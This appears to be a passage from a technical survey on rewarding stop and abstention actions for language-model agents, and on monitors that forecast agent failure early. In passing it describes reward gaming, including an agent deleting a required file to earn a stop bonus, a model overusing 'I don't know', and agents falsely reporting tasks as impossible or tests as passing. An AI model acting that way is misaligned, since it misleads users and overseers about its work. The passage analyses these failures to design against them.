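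They prove that varying the length can help, using an argument like the one for the interruption rule. Suppose an agent always acts for the same number of steps, and that number is then changed in just one situation. If the agent reaches the situation in 30% of attempts and the change raises its chance of success from there by 20 percentage points, its overall success rate rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points.

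PACE beat the best fixed length in all seven settings and made fewer decisions on average. It solved 60.9% of sliding puzzles, compared with 45.3% for the best fixed length, and led by 8.6 to 13.1 points on text-based household and science tasks. The smallest gain was in Sokoban, at 35.9% against 32.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 64 puzzles, which would make the difference two puzzles.

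Li and colleagues picked the best fixed length after seeing the results, which favours the fixed policies. But they tested the fixed policies on a model that had learned to vary its length, which probably puts those policies at a disadvantage. With the best fixed length, the model solved 48.4% of sliding puzzles and 34.4% of Sokoban puzzles before reinforcement learning, and slightly fewer afterwards. A fair test would need a separate model trained for each fixed length.

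The model's choices suggest that a few extra checks at the right moments can matter a good deal. On science tasks of medium length, it chose to carry out all eight actions in 83% of its decisions, yet its success rate was 20 points higher than with a fixed length of eight. The experiment doesn't show which of the shorter sequences accounted for the improvement.

Asking a model to choose its own length, without training it to do so, gave inconsistent results. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles this way, compared with 43.8% for the best fixed length tested. On short science tasks, letting the model choose did worse, at 46.3% against 58.2%.

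The limit on decisions teaches the agent to finish in time but not when to give up, because stopping early earns it nothing.

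## Setting the reward for a stop action that ends the task

A stop action ends the task, so the agent receives no later reward that could indicate whether stopping was a good idea, and the designer has to set a reward for stopping itself. The simplest choice is a fixed reward for every stop. It has solid theoretical support, but the agent gets the same reward for abandoning a task it could have finished as for recognising an infeasible one. A label-conditional stop reward avoids this problem by depending on whether the task was infeasible, but it needs a correct label for every training task.

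### Replacing a learned value with a chosen one

For an option, the value on arrival in a state is (1 − β)Q + βV, where Q is the value of continuing and V the value of choosing again. For a final stop, let β be the probability that the agent picks the stop action and B the reward for picking it. The value is then

(1 − β)Q + βB,

so training makes stopping more likely wherever Q is below B.

More experience corrects a wrong estimate of V but not a wrong B, because the designer sets B. If stopping is worth 0.1 to the people who run the agent but the designer sets B to 0.4, a well-trained agent stops whenever its chance of success is below 40%. Barreto and colleagues also compared a bonus with the value of continuing, but there a higher-level player takes over after the option ends, so a badly chosen bonus does less damage.

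A deliberation cost has the wrong sign for this problem, because Harb and colleagues designed it to make options last longer. If a cost of η applied to a final stop, the agent would stop only when Q < B − η, so an agent that already works on infeasible tasks until its budget runs out would stop even less often. Copying an existing implementation may have no effect. Ammoura and colleagues, for example, set both the deliberation cost and the value on arrival to zero when an episode ends.

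An agent that persists too long needs either a bonus for stopping or a penalty for each further step. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a per-step penalty for an agent that can refine its internal calculations several times before it acts. Training penalizes each refinement, so a higher probability of stopping early lowers the expected penalty. The agent still has to act after it stops refining, so a hasty stop affects its later rewards. A penalty on each step of a whole task lacks this check, because stopping ends the task and no later rewards follow.

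A designer also has to give each kind of ending its own reward. Kostrikov and colleagues learned a reward for the state after the end, which removed the bias caused by a default value of zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that a task may end in several ways, only some of which mean that the agent completed it. A language model agent's attempt can end in success, a stop or an exhausted budget, and a single shared reward would make it harder for the agent to learn the differences it needs to learn.

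*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a test for bias toward ending episodes early or late. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that does well in only one version probably has a built-in bias, which a designer would want to find before adding a stop reward.

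### A fixed reward for abstaining

Davidov and colleagues analyse a fixed stop reward in *Knowing When to Quit*. They add an abstention action to the tokens a language model can produce. It halts the response and earns a fixed reward B, above 0 and at most 1, which stands for the value of a fallback such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. With the usual 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that abstains on a share α of questions and answers a share S of the others correctly has an average reward of

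αB + (1 − α)S.

The best policy follows from looking at one point in the response. If the model abstains there with probability q, its expected reward is

qB + (1 − q) × (value of continuing).

This is linear in q, so the best q is either 0 or 1. The model should always abstain if continuing is worth less than B, and never abstain otherwise.

That condition is circular, because the value of continuing depends on whether the model will abstain later. Davidov and colleagues get round this by using the original model, which never abstains. Their rule tracks the probability p that the original model would go on to give a correct answer, and abstains as soon as

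p < B.

This rule has several proven guarantees, all of which assume that the exact value of p is available at every token. Adding the rule never lowers a model's average reward, and raises it if the model ever reaches a point where p is below B, because the rule replaces continuations worth less than B with B and leaves the rest unchanged. It also does at least as well as deciding whether to abstain based only on the question, since it makes the same decision at the start and can still abstain later.

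If no single token changes p by more than L, abstaining partway through a response gains at most L, because p was still at least B one token earlier. If L is 0.05 and the model abstains partway through 20% of its responses, those abstentions add at most 0.01 to the average reward. Abstaining before the first token can gain more, up to B. These limits don't include saved computation, because the reward doesn't penalize tokens.

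Training usually also penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. The original model gives the abstention action zero probability, which would make this penalty undefined, so Davidov and colleagues calculate the penalty over the other tokens only. Anyone who adds a new stop action to an existing model faces the same problem.

### When the rule stops too soon

Because the rule looks at a model that never abstains, it ignores the chance to wait a little and then decide. Suppose B is 0.3 and p has fallen to 0.2, so the rule abstains and earns 0.3. But suppose the next step would settle the matter, raising p to 0.8 one time in four and lowering it to 0 otherwise. Taking that step and then deciding is worth

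0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425.

Davidov and colleagues call the difference of 0.125 the expected recovery surplus. It limits how much a rule that decides only at a fixed point can outperform theirs. Their rule is guaranteed to do at least as well only if low values of p do not recover before that point.

They also prove that no other policy can beat the rule if the original model is already the best possible and training applies no penalty for drift. In plain text generation, choosing a token only adds it to the text, so a perfect model's chance of success never changes as it writes, and waiting has no benefit.

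The optimality result does not apply to agents that use tools, because even a perfect agent cannot know in advance what a search or a test run will return. This conclusion is an inference from the set-up, not one of the paper's theorems. One tool result can also change p by much more than one token does, so the limit on the gain is looser and waiting for a result can be worth more.

### Testing the rule with a probe

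The experiments test the threshold rule with a probe, a small network that reads the language model's internal activity and estimates p after every token. The system halts the response when the estimate falls below a threshold. The experiments do not test training with a stop reward, and the language models do not learn to use the abstention action.

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. They compared it with methods that decide whether to abstain based on the question alone, or once after a fixed number of tokens. The rule gave the highest accuracy on the remaining questions at every abstention rate. The table shows the results for the competition problems when each method abstained on 90% of them.

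| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best other method | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

These gains come with many false aborts. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini solves about 16 when it never abstains. When it answers only ten, with 64% accuracy, it solves about six, so roughly ten of the 90 abstentions stopped a response that would have been correct. For Qwen, about 34 of the 90 did. A 90% abstention rate therefore yields more reward than never abstaining only if B is above 0.11 for Phi-3-mini and above 0.38 for Qwen.

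Raising B makes the model abstain more often, and in these results it answers the remaining questions more accurately. The paper twice states the opposite, that a lower B gives higher accuracy, so a designer should go by the results.

The rule usually halted responses in their first half. Abstaining based on the question alone saves more tokens because none of the response is generated. The rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as that method at a 10% abstention rate, and 92–95% as many at a 90% rate. Outside mathematics, on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, abstaining on 30% made all remaining responses non-toxic, while the best alternative had to abstain on 60%.

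To reach a target abstention rate, the probe only has to rank responses correctly, even if its estimates of p are inaccurate. The actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. If B is meant to be the real value of the fallback, however, the estimates have to match the true probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues see room for improvement in that match.

All the mathematics problems had answers, so the experiments cover tasks that were too hard for the model but not infeasible tasks. A fixed B is also the same for every abstention. Davidov and colleagues suggest making B depend on the state, since a question the model has nearly solved may be worth continuing to work on even at moderate confidence.

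### Penalising failure instead of rewarding the stop

Many designers leave the reward for stopping at zero and penalise wrong answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, study a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), so it beats abstaining when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

For an agent that maximises reward, a penalty of λ for failure creates the same incentive as a fixed bonus for stopping. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the agent's choices, and the rewards become 1 for success, 0 for failure and λ/(1 + λ) for stopping. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a bonus of 0.5, and a penalty of 0.25 to a bonus of 0.2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version in which the designer sets the threshold τ directly. A correct answer earns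 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, so at τ = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

Models may respond differently to incentives that are equivalent in theory. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a finding by Zong and colleagues that the reward for abstaining affected models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors did. Training can also fail to teach the threshold. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training drifts towards abstaining on every question, including those where answering would earn more.

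A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% for every question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, consider this too rigid and derive a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at the same question succeed:

reward for abstaining = 1 − 2p.

A stop reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. The threshold for stopping is still 50%, because the average reward for an attempt is 2p − 1, which is less than 1 − 2p exactly when p is below 50%. The new reward doubles the difference between the two choices, so it may strengthen the training signal.

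Pan and colleagues also point out that when training compares a group of attempts, any stop bonus weakens the learning signal from a rare success. Suppose one attempt out of eight is correct, three are wrong and four abstain, so p is 0.25. If abstaining earns 0, the correct attempt has a normalised advantage of about 1.9. If abstaining earns 0.5, the group average rises and that advantage falls to about 1.3. Pan and colleagues therefore leave the rewards unchanged and adjust only the advantage of the abstentions, after normalisation.

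### Paying only for correct stops

A designer who knows which training tasks are infeasible can pay for a stop only when it is right. The threshold for this kind of reward follows from a short calculation, which does not come from the papers above. Let

- f be the probability, given what the agent has seen so far, that the task is feasible
- s be the chance of success if it is feasible
- C be the cost of the remaining work
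- a be the reward for stopping on an infeasible task
- b be the penalty for stopping on a feasible one.

Success earns 1, and continuing means going on to the end. The two choices are then worth

continuing: fs − C

stopping: (1 − f)a − fb.

Stopping is better when (1 − f)a − fb > fs − C, which rearranges to

f < (a + C)/(a + b + s).

If every stop gets a fixed bonus B, the condition becomes f < (B + C)/s. The table lists the threshold for several rewards, with s = 0.6 and C = 0.1.

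| Reward for stopping | The agent stops when f is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.167 |
| 0.2 for any stop | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for any stop | 1 |
| 0.5 if infeasible, 0 if feasible | 0.545 |
| 0.5 if infeasible, −0.5 if feasible | 0.375 |
| 0.5 if infeasible, −1 if feasible | 0.286 |

With a fixed bonus of 0.5 for stopping, the agent stops on every task unless it is certain that the task is feasible, and even then trying earns no more than stopping. If the agent gets the bonus only when the task is labeled infeasible, it stops when the probability that the task is feasible is below 0.545, so it still gives up on some tasks that are more likely feasible than not. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for wrong stops lowers this threshold to 0.375.

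The label-conditional reward is also less sensitive to differences in difficulty. If s falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold for a fixed bonus of 0.2 rises from 0.5 to 1, so the agent abandons every hard task it has any doubt about. For the label-conditional reward with b = 0.5, the threshold rises only from 0.375 to 0.46.

A model can stop too early even when it earns a bonus for stopping only if its output is correct. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise its own images and declare when it was finished. At first, the model lost 0.5 for a wrong declaration and earned nothing extra for a correct one. They then added a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct. By their calculation, this lowered the confidence needed to make stopping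 worthwhile from 100% to 50%, and final accuracy fell from 82% to 79% because the model stopped too early. They made both changes at once, so the bonus may not be solely responsible.

The values of a, b and C should correspond to real quantities. The reward a is the value to the user of correctly reporting that a task is infeasible, beyond the work this saves. The penalty b is the harm a false report does beyond the lost success, for example by leading a user to cancel a project that could have gone ahead. In *Bench2Robust*, an agent that hands over a solvable task too early forfeits the reward for completing it but receives no further penalty, which corresponds to b = 0.

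To set C, the designer has to decide how much computation is worth. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a rule that ends an attempt when the model predicts that the task is impossible. Depending on the model, the rule saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If a success is worth 1, the rule is worth using only when the tokens it saves are worth at least 0.016 to 0.042 per attempt.

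A high b can make the agent continue with a task that is feasible but beyond its ability. Suppose the agent is certain that the task can be done, but has only a 5% chance of doing it. With C = 0.1, continuing is worth −0.05. If b is 0, stopping is worth 0, so the agent sensibly stops. If b is 0.5, stopping is worth −0.5, so the agent continues, though it will almost certainly fail. Continuing an attempt that ends in failure is a false continue, and here the reward causes it. A designer who wants the agent to give up on such tasks has to base the label on what the agent can do, or keep b small.

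### Checking before stopping

The threshold assumes that the agent either stops now or works to the end. In practice it can often find out more first, for example by listing the tools it has or testing whether it has permission to edit a file. Suppose f is 0.5, and a check that costs 0.02 shows for certain whether the task is feasible. With s = 0.6, C = 0.1, a = 0.5 and b = 0, the choices are worth:

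- stopping now: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- working to the end: 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.20
- checking first: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48.

Since f is below the threshold of 0.545, stopping now is worth more than working to the end, but checking is worth nearly twice as much as either. Checking is the best choice for any f between 0.04 and 0.97, so the threshold hardly matters when a check is reliable and carries only a small penalty. Even a check that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction is worth 0.425.

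If stopping always earns a fixed bonus of 0.5, the agent has no reason to check first, because checking is still worth 0.48. It maximises its reward by giving up immediately, without learning anything about the task.

This depends on the size of the bonus as well as its form. At f = 0.5, checking beats an immediate stop as long as the fixed bonus is below 0.46. With a bonus of 0.2, checking is worth 0.33 and stopping immediately is worth 0.2. But the limit depends on how much a feasible task is worth to the agent, which here is s − C = 0.5. If s is only 0.3, a feasible task is worth 0.2, and a bonus of 0.2 is enough to make stopping immediately better than checking. A developer training one agent on tasks of varying difficulty would need a fixed bonus small enough for the hardest tasks, which would make it a weak reward for stopping on the rest.

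In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which waiting brings better information but some opportunities expire. They prove that when an action will remain available, an agent can safely delay it if the expected gain from the information is at least as large as the cost of the delay. A stop action normally remains available until the agent uses it, and it cannot be undone. In the example with the label-conditional reward, the check improves the agent's expected reward by 0.25 before its cost, and the delay costs 0.02, so the condition is met.

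### Rewarding early detection

A label-conditional bonus keeps its value over time, so it gives the agent no reason to stop early. A per-step penalty would correct this, but it would also make the agent give up on long feasible tasks.

Discounting the bonus is more selective. *CaRT* (2025) trains a model to decide when it has gathered enough information, for example to diagnose a patient. The reward for ending after t steps is

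γᵗ × (reward for the result),

so an early correct decision earns more than a late one. Applied to a bonus of 0.5 with γ = 0.99, the formula gives 0.45 for a correct stop at step 10 and 0.30 at step 50. The agent can still afford to investigate. At f = 0.5, an immediate stop earns the bonus only half the time, and ten steps of checking would reduce the bonus by just a tenth.

Some designers use a straight line instead of a geometric discount. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) compares such rewards for a statistical test that has to detect an effect within N observations. The alternatives to a flat reward of 1 are

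1 − t/N and 1 + (1 − t/N).

With N = 100, a detection at step 90 earns 0.1 under the first formula and 1.1 under the second. If the first were used for a stop action, an agent that discovered the problem late would gain almost nothing by stopping. The second gives larger rewards for earlier stops but always at least 1 for a correct one. A designer would have to scale it down so that stopping does not earn more than success.

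Discounting a fixed bonus further strengthens the incentive to stop immediately, because the agent loses part of the bonus while it investigates. If the penalty for a wrong stop also shrinks over time, an agent that expects to be wrong gains by delaying. It is therefore safer to discount only the bonus.

### Keeping the label out of the agent's control

An agent must not set its own stop bonus, for the same reason that it cannot learn a deliberation cost from reward. Few designers would let it choose the bonus directly, but it can still influence a label-conditional reward if it can influence the label.

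Feasibility labels are safest when they are set before the agent attempts the task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to produce such labels by running several agents on tasks with a fixed set of tools and keeping the successful runs. Any tool that appears in every successful run of a task counts as critical, and the task is labeled infeasible once its critical tools are removed. The original task is feasible, since at least one agent completed it. The label for the altered task is less certain, because there may be another way to complete it that none of the agents used. If that label is wrong, the agent receives a reward for giving up on a task it could have done.

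An agent could manipulate a checker that judges feasibility when the agent stops. Suppose a task is feasible, the agent has a 40% chance of success, and C is 0.1, so that continuing is worth 0.3. If the agent deletes a file that the task requires and then stops, the checker will label the task infeasible and the agent will receive 0.5, which is more than it would expect from continuing. Basing the feasibility label on the initial state removes this incentive.

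The label can also depend on the agent's behaviour. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions by searching for information. They have no labels showing which questions are beyond the model's ability, so they infer this from groups of eight attempts. If none of the eight is correct, each attempt that ended in "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5.

In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, each real attempt at a question succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1 if it does, so trying is worth 0.20 on average. If the other seven attempts all try to answer, they all fail with probability 0.8⁷ = 0.21, and saying "I don't know" is worth 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.10. But if the other seven all say "I don't know", none of them can be correct, so saying it too earns the full 0.5. "I don't know" has the higher expected reward once the model tries to answer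 on fewer than about 61% of its attempts. As the model tries less often, the bonus becomes more likely and approaches a fixed 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that their model used "I don't know" as a shortcut, and they added a mechanism that suspends the bonus during early training.

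## Finding out how early failure can be predicted

Every stopping rule compares a reward with the agent's chance of success, so it works only if that chance can be estimated while the agent is still working. In 2026 several groups measured the accuracy of such estimates on recorded runs, mostly by training a separate program, called a monitor, to watch the agent. Monitors can save money, but their early forecasts are weak, and much of their apparent accuracy may come from detecting hard tasks rather than runs that have gone wrong.

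### Labelling earlier steps with the final outcome

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict when a coding agent will fail. They took finished runs on 4,867 programming tasks and cut each run into windows. A window holds the agent's last three actions, their results and the number of steps so far. They labeled every window from a failed run "abort". They labeled windows from a successful run "continue", or "deliver" in the last two steps.

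The labels are crude, because the first window of a failed run counts as an example of failure even if the agent hadn't made a mistake yet. Liang and colleagues note that such a label doesn't show that the run could not have recovered. A run that eventually passes also counts as a success regardless of the resources it used, whereas the question in *BAGEN* is whether a run will finish within a budget.

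The monitor's score is the probability it assigns to "abort", averaged over five trained copies of a model with seven billion parameters. It scores the run at step 5 and every three steps thereafter, and the run ends as soon as one score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers found the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. For agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, they had 90 such runs and allowed at most 5% to be falsely aborted, which rounds down to four runs. The threshold is therefore just above the fifth-highest of the 90 maximum scores.

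The usual measure of a forecast like this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At step 5, the monitor had an AUC of 0.642 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.645 on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks. The same models without the training had AUCs of 0.494 and 0.450, so the training clearly improved the predictions, but the trained monitor still ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly.

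Liang and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses only the step count, and its AUC was between 0.471 and 0.528. This comparison covers all the checks, grouped by how much money the run had already spent. Runs in the same group have taken similar numbers of steps, so the step count can do little to distinguish them. The result therefore does not show that run length is uninformative in general.

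### Cost per retained solve

To judge whether stopping pays, Liang and colleagues calculate

cost per retained solve = (cost of the agent's work + cost of monitoring) / (successful runs that the monitor did not stop).

Let g be the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successes lost to false aborts. The cost per retained solve falls when

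g > m + r.

With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, 425 complete runs cost $28.44 and 306 of them succeeded, so each success cost about 9.3 cents. The monitor stopped three of the successful runs (1.0%) and six of the failing ones (5.0%). This saved about 7% of the agent's costs, while monitoring added 1.5%. Even with the three lost successes, the cost per remaining success fell by 4.5%.

This measure suits a developer who has a fixed budget and plenty of other tasks to spend it on. For a single batch of tasks, it can make stopping look better than it is. With the monitor, the total bill fell by about $1.55 and three fewer tasks were solved, so the monitor was worthwhile only if a solved task was worth less than about 50 cents.

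For each setting, the table compares the monitor with the most expensive of the three large models that Liang and colleagues tested as judges. The judges read the same windows and estimated the probability of failure.

| Agent and tasks | Monitor | Successes kept | Failures caught | Cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | StopLoss | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
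| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | StopLoss | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | StopLoss | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 29.0% | +59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | StopLoss | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

Both the savings and the losses are larger on SWE-bench Pro. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed. For a single batch, using the monitor is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about 1.6 times what it costs to produce.

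False aborts rose from 1.0% to 27.8%, above the 5% target, even though the threshold was the same as on Verified and the monitor ranked runs about equally well. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs go through more checks and so have more chances to cross the threshold. A developer would have to reset the threshold for each new kind of task.

Large models can forecast failure better than a small monitor such as StopLoss, whose main advantage is its price. On Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.561 for StopLoss, but its checks cost 45% of the agent's original bill and avoided only 16% of it. A StopLoss check costs about $0.00024, and the GPT judges cost 9 to 74 times as much. On Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the agent's work is more expensive, Claude Opus 5 made fewer false aborts than StopLoss, caught more failures and still saved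 money.

Individual runs suggest that the small monitor responds to visible trouble. It scored one run at 0.955 when the agent was repeatedly trying to recover its terminal, but that run later passed. It missed a failed run in which the agent had reported that its own tests were passing, and the score for that run never rose above 0.550.

### Reading the agent's hidden state

A monitor that reads only text can miss information inside the agent's network. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict failure from the network's internal activations at the end of each action. The agents were small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, working on a crafting game (TextCraft) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). In TextCraft, the AUC after the first round was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, the AUC for one model rose from 0.59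 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

The probes check each run after each of its first six rounds, and a run must pass all the checks to continue. False aborts can therefore add up, so limiting the errors of each check separately is not enough. If two checks each pass 98% of the successful runs, together they pass 98% if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

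Ruan and colleagues instead set a target for the whole cascade, such as keeping 90% of successful runs. Each check can have one of six levels of strictness, and they try all 46,656 combinations on a separate set of tasks. They then choose the combination that saves the most tokens among those that exceed the target by at least two percentage points.

The cascade saved 25% to 60% of the tokens at the 90% target and 14% to 45% at the 95% target, depending on the model and task. In the best case at the 90% target, it saved 60.2%, while the best single check saved 40.1%. Simple behavioural signals, such as error messages and the probability of the agent's words, worked less well. For one model on the shopping task, they saved 9.9% at the 95% target, while the probes saved 41.6%.

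The extra two points make it likely that the cascade meets its target but do not guarantee it. For a guarantee, the developer has to fix the cascade and test it on new successful runs. Even if it stops none of n successes, the developer can be 95% confident only that it keeps a share of at least

0.05^(1/n).

Guaranteeing that 98% of successes are kept therefore requires 149 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% requires 299. The calculation assumes the runs are independent, so several attempts at one task probably provide less evidence than as many attempts at different tasks. The guarantee no longer holds if the tasks or the agent change.

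### Hard tasks or failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that a high AUC need not mean that a monitor can recognise a failing run. They describe two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor ignores the runs and always gives the second task a higher score. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. The monitor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the other 18, which count as half. Its AUC is

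(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90,

although it can't distinguish a good attempt at either task from a bad one.

In larger collections, over 99.9% of the pairs compare different tasks or different agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore calculated the AUC only between attempts by the same agent at the same task. By this measure, most monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, and probes on the hidden states of two coding models averaged about 0.51. Ruan and colleagues used different models and tasks, so this doesn't refute their result, but it suggests that their early signal may largely reflect task difficulty. StopLoss has the same ambiguity, because each agent attempted each task only once.

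Forecasts improve later in a run, at least for weaker agents. The same-task AUC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten with older Llama models, but stayed near 0.50 even after twenty with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. Across 17 models in another collection, this AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest, so failure may become harder to predict early as agents improve.

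Failure is hard to predict early, partly because the evidence often does not exist yet. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small fraction of turns are highly relevant to the final failure, and that these tend to come late. *PrefixGuard* (2026) gives an example of runs that begin identically and end differently, which a monitor cannot tell apart from the shared opening alone.

Predicting failure from a task's difficulty is useful if stopping ends the task, because the agent then needs only its overall chance of success. But an agent that can judge difficulty at the start would save more by not attempting hard tasks at all. If the agent tries again after stopping, difficulty doesn't help it decide whether to stop, because the next attempt faces the same task.

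Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated monitors of different quality under a fixed token budget. Early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only once the same-task AUC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. This threshold is high partly because they compared early stopping with a system that already chose tasks by expected success per token. StopLoss was compared with running every task to the end, which is easier to improve on.

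### Starting again after a predicted failure

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a monitor for coding agents that can stop a run from step 20 onward, out of at most 100 steps. Its training data includes pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that it learns more than how hard the task is. With a target of 5% false aborts, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four agents. For the Qwen3.6-27B agent, it saved 20.4%, while a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%. Length alone therefore accounted for more than half of that saving, in contrast to the StopLoss baseline.

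The researchers then let the same agent try again after each stop. The new attempt starts without the old conversation, but the agent can inspect the old code changes and apply them if they look useful. With a looser target of 25% false aborts, the Qwen3.6-27B agent solved its task in 71.8% of runs, up from 66.6%, and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting without the old changes raised the solve rate only to 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens.

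A formula from Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, explains the difference. Let p be the share of runs that would have failed, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Intervening helps when pr > (1 − p)d, or

p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues apply this to all runs, but it works equally well for only the runs a monitor stops. In the restart experiment, about 59% of the stopped runs would have failed. Restarting from nothing rescued 20% of those runs and ruined 27.5% of the ones that would have succeeded. At those rates, restarting helps only if more than 58% of the stopped runs would have failed, so the gain was almost zero. When the agent could use the changes from the stopped run, restarting rescued 29% and ruined 9%, which lowered the threshold to 23%.

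Even when failure is predicted accurately, a harmful intervention can lower an agent's success rate. The monitor that Vasudev and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, it undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of general assistant tasks, one agent's success rate fell from 47% to between 12% and 17%. Ending the task is the extreme case, with r = 0 and d = 1. The threshold is then 100%, so stopping can never increase the number of solved tasks in a batch. Its benefit has to come from the work it saves or from the value of telling the user.

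### Failing runs and infeasible tasks

In the restart experiment, 29% of the correctly stopped runs led to a successful second attempt. The monitor had been right about the run, and the task was still feasible. SWE-bench consists of issues that developers had already fixed, so a monitor trained on it may never have seen an infeasible task. The studies use labels with three different meanings:

| What the label records | Studies | Could another attempt succeed? |
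|---|---|---|
| This run ends in failure | Liang and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | Yes, if the task is feasible |
| The question is beyond this model | *Stop Before You Fail* | Probably only with a better model |
| No permitted actions complete the task | *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* | No |

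*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that a reasoning model's hidden states help separate questions it can solve from those it can't, even before it starts to answer. The signal was weaker for programming than for mathematics, perhaps because a model often has to start working on a programming problem before its difficulty becomes clear.

Recognising an infeasible task requires different evidence from predicting a failed run. If a task requires a payment and the agent has no payment tool, the list of tools is enough to show that the task is infeasible before the first step. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* tested nine models on such tasks and told them to judge feasibility before acting. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Models used two to five times as many tokens when they continued and failed as when they stopped. Having one model plan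 the task and another carry it out cut the rate of wrongly continuing to 2.6% for the best pair, probably because the planner had to list the necessary capabilities first. But a planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so this rate is hard to interpret without a count of false aborts.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents recognised that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable planning puzzles, and wrongly made that claim in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. The agents gave up far too rarely, but they were right in 32 of the 33 attempts where they did.

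If a developer used run failure to decide when to reward stopping, the agent would also earn the reward on feasible tasks that it happened to fail. It could then learn to report hard tasks as impossible.

### An outside monitor or the agent's own action

An outside monitor leaves the agent unchanged, and a developer can adjust its threshold without retraining. A text-based monitor also works with models whose internals are private. The main weakness of an outside monitor is that it may not transfer to other agents. StopLoss was trained on data from GPT agents and caught none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on SWE-bench Verified, even with a threshold set for that agent. It also receives only three steps at a time and cannot run checks.

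An agent with its own stop action can run such checks and tell the user why it stopped, but without suitable training its forecasts are poor. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked three agents to estimate their chance of success on coding tasks. They succeeded on 22% to 35% of the tasks, and all systematically overestimated their chances. An agent that stops only when its own estimate is low would therefore continue too often. The probe results suggest that a network can contain useful information about failure that does not show in its behaviour, but they don't show that the agent can use it to decide when to stop.

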